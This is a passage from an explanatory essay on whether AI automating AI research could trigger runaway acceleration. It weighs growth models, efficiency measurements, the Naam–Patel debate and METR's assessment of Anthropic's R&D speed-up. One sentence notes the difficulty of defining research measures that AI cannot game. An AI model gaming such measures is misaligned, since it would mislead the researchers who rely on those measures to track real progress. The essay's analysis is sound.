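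An acceleration could also be temporary or narrow. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts total compute use by just under half, so progress speeds up briefly and then stalls, as Thorstad's bottleneck argument predicts. Or AI might become much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, without improving as much at other things people want from it. The loop would still keep accelerating, because it requires only the skills that AI research uses.

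Two of the paper's nine economists work at METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) says the most uncertain link is how research responds to AI capability. It finds none of the evidence for bottlenecks overwhelming and says that "we cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities". The labs could reduce this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for AI coding grew 100-fold in six months, but not how large the share is.

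The scarcity of computers may also ease, because more capable AI earns money that labs can spend on chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this economic loop, along with links between software research and other kinds of research. In its simulation, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it as long as automation spreads quickly enough. A singularity here is a vertical asymptote, so by Ord's argument real growth would fall behind the model once training runs and chip factories couldn't get any faster, though a great deal could happen before then.

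## Do measurements show AI progress approaching a limit?

If AI software were close to its bounded optimum, few better programs would be left to find, so each extra unit of research would improve the software less than the one before. In the growth model, this means the returns to research ($r$) would be falling. If the software were far below the optimum, returns could stay steady for years. If performance has a ceiling, extra compute would also bring smaller and smaller gains as AI approached that ceiling.

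Progress alone doesn't reveal the returns, because research input has been growing too. Suppose a lab's software efficiency and its cumulative research both double in one year. The next year could go in either of these ways:

| | Growth in cumulative research | Growth in efficiency | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 times | 2 times | 1 |
| Next year, with a hiring spree | 4 times | 2 times | 0.5 |
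| Next year, with a hiring freeze | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1 |

Progress looks as fast as before during the hiring spree, even though the returns have halved, and the freeze slows it without changing the returns.

A jump in training compute can be misleading too. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several explanations for an unusually strong result from Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. One is that Anthropic trained a much larger model, since Mythos costs about five times as much. Such a jump brings future progress forward, but a lab can't keep increasing its compute at that rate.

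### How fast training efficiency has improved

Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier estimates of a 44-fold gain in image recognition from 2012 to 2019, or 1.7 times a year, and a 22,000-fold gain in language models from 2012 to 2023, which again comes to about 2.5 times a year. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true total for language models may be about ten times lower, because the newer models also used more compute and it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of better algorithms. The yearly gain would then be about 2.0 times.

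The two main figures for language models show no slowdown. But returns to research could still have fallen if research input grew faster in the later years than in the earlier ones, and nobody has good data on whether it did.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the individual gains, so the improvements partly overlap. Including ideas they didn't test themselves, they estimate that a decade of progress made small training runs less than 100 times more efficient.

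Most of the missing gain seems to appear only in larger runs. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which process text one word at a time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced them. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The estimated gap at 2017 compute levels is about 77-fold.

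Extrapolating to 2023, Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold. The change from LSTMs to transformers contributes a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla study's better rule for dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text contributes a factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

The measured rate of progress therefore depends on which method is used as the baseline. Suppose the transformer's efficiency advantage over LSTMs doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, and that compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they did for notable models. Then, even without new ideas, efficiency rises by about 50% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays constant when measured against the first transformers.

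The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated from much smaller models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the source of the 22,000-fold estimate, looked for such effects of scale in data on published models and found them negligible. The experiments are better evidence that the effect exists, because published models differ in many ways at once, but the size of the effect at today's scale is uncertain.

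This finding weakens estimates of $r$ that treat past gains as if they had come from research alone, but it doesn't show that software progress would stop if compute stayed fixed. An AI in a large data centre would get the full benefit of an idea as good as the transformer at once, because it already has a large machine. But it would first have to recognise the idea, and the advantage may look modest in a small test. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with tiny models, but they knew what to look for.

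Better training data has also contributed to progress. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) describes a comparison of public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that data explained more of the progress in initial training than design did. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data at no more than threefold and left it out of their total because the estimates were so uncertain. The comparison starts after the switch to transformers and so leaves out the gain from that design change, which means the two results conflict less than they seem to.

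### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Ramez Naam's 2014 calculation had to assume how quickly AI research gets harder, but his newer estimate uses measurements. In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) grants that AI already helps to improve AI, but concludes that this feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself.

Naam's chart of the loop's strength refers to the model by Cunningham and colleagues, in which the strength is the product of the loop's elasticities and has to exceed 1. His estimate therefore puts today's strength between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures give about 0.56, which is also too weak, but only by a factor of 1.8.

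Anthropic's models have gained 16 points on Epoch AI's capability index since early 2025. If $r$ is 1, Naam's loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 means that those points made Anthropic's research only 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive. If $r$ is 0.4, the lowest value implied by the data that Cunningham and colleagues collected, the range is 1.9 to 3.4. Anthropic's engineers report a fourfold gain. If Naam's estimate is right, then returns to research are low, the engineers are greatly exaggerating, or some of both.

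Naam expects a weak loop. He argues that real AI research is harder than the tasks in benchmarks, that impressive numbers bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may then be needed just to prevent a slowdown. For example, suppose research effort must triple every year to keep progress steady, but staff and computers together only double it. AI must then make them 1.5 times as productive every year just to maintain that pace.

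He also wrote that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. He admits that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that better data are needed. The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the essay, is agnostic because the case rests on many assumptions. Smith also doubts that the dispute matters much, because he expects AI in 2040 to look "godlike" either way.

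The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel draws a very different conclusion from some of the same kinds of evidence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Naam thinks OpenAI's data show how weak the loop is, whereas Patel points to an OpenAI report that, over one summer, the heaviest AI users among its researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day to more than $7,000 worth. He also cites Anthropic's statement that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

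These figures show that labs use AI far more than they used to, but they don't show how much faster research goes as a result. The quantity of code doesn't show this either. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, and adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

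Patel has a better answer to the claim that real research is much harder than benchmarks. He argues that AI research is unusually easy to check, because a lab can directly measure whether a new method predicts unseen text better. He also expects improvements to carry over to other tasks, since researchers invented the transformer for translation and it also works for images and much else. One critic, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the difficulty is in defining measures that AI can't game. Patel suggested some that would be hard to game, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Those tests would show whether an AI had become more capable in general, but they could be slow to run, and somebody would still have to decide which abilities to test.

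Even if Patel is right that AI will soon do AI research, this doesn't refute Naam, who asks whether the loop of AI improving AI would run away even with no people in it. Patel imagines that automation will compress the progress from GPT-3 to GPT-6, which took about six years, into one year. A single large speed-up could do that even if the loop were too weak to sustain itself.

### Inside Anthropic

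The most detailed evidence on whether progress has accelerated is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR received no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models for the work.

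METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this lower figure may be because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is only a correction. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3.

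*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration. Compute growth was the most obvious alternative to AI's help as an explanation, and the one Todd raised about Mythos. METR's best guess is that AI's help accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

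Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe which kinds of evidence were missing. It says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

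Anthropic's safety policy treats a twofold speed-up from AI as a warning threshold, so small differences around that figure matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the company's public report in August put the speed-up at less than a factor of 2, while a private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

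### Faster progress without a runaway

METR found that progress has accelerated, but even a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can speed progress up. Suppose growth in staff and computers would double software efficiency four times on its own, and the loop has a strength of 0.5. The better AI from those four doublings helps researchers achieve two more, which lead to one more, then half of one, and so on. The total is eight, so progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. Progress would slow down if staff and computers stopped growing.

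In general, a loop of strength $m$ below 1 eventually makes progress $1/(1-m)$ times as fast. We can use this to convert METR's estimates into rough loop strengths, assuming that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case:

| Speed relative to March 2024–October 2025 | Speed without AI's help | Speed-up from AI | Implied loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.06 | 1.23 | 0.18 |
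| 2 times | 1.2 | 1.67 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 1.4 | 2.14 | 0.53 |

Naam's range of 0.1 to 0.2 fits the lowest of these speeds. METR's central estimate implies a stronger loop than he allows, but the loop would still have to be 2.5 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam's main conclusion is therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but his factor of 5 to 10 looks too high unless the true acceleration is near the bottom of METR's range.

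The calculation probably understates the loop's strength. Some of Anthropic's progress comes from larger training runs, so software progress must have sped up by more than total progress did. The formula also gives the speed-up after the loop has taken full effect, but AI has made a large difference to research for only about a year. A loop stronger than 1 could also have produced a doubling by now, with a much larger acceleration to follow.

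A later measurement could show how strong the loop is. If staff and computers keep growing at their present rates, progress should settle at a new, faster pace if the loop is weak, but keep speeding up if it is strong enough. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a simple extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment. The extrapolation assumes that each speed-up will bring another, which one doubling can't show. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

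The absence of strongly diminishing returns is some evidence that Anthropic's software isn't yet close to a limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. If $r$ stayed constant until the bounded optimum, a lab seven doublings below the optimum and a lab 40 doublings below it would make identical progress until the nearer one stopped. If $r$ fell evenly from 2 today to 0 at the optimum, five doublings would reduce it to 1 if the optimum were ten doublings away, but only to 1.75 if it were 40 away. Current estimates of $r$ range from 0.4 to 2.1, so researchers would miss a fall to 1.75 and might well miss a fall to 1. Even a clear fall could come from a shortage of data or of computers for experiments, while far better programs remained to be found.
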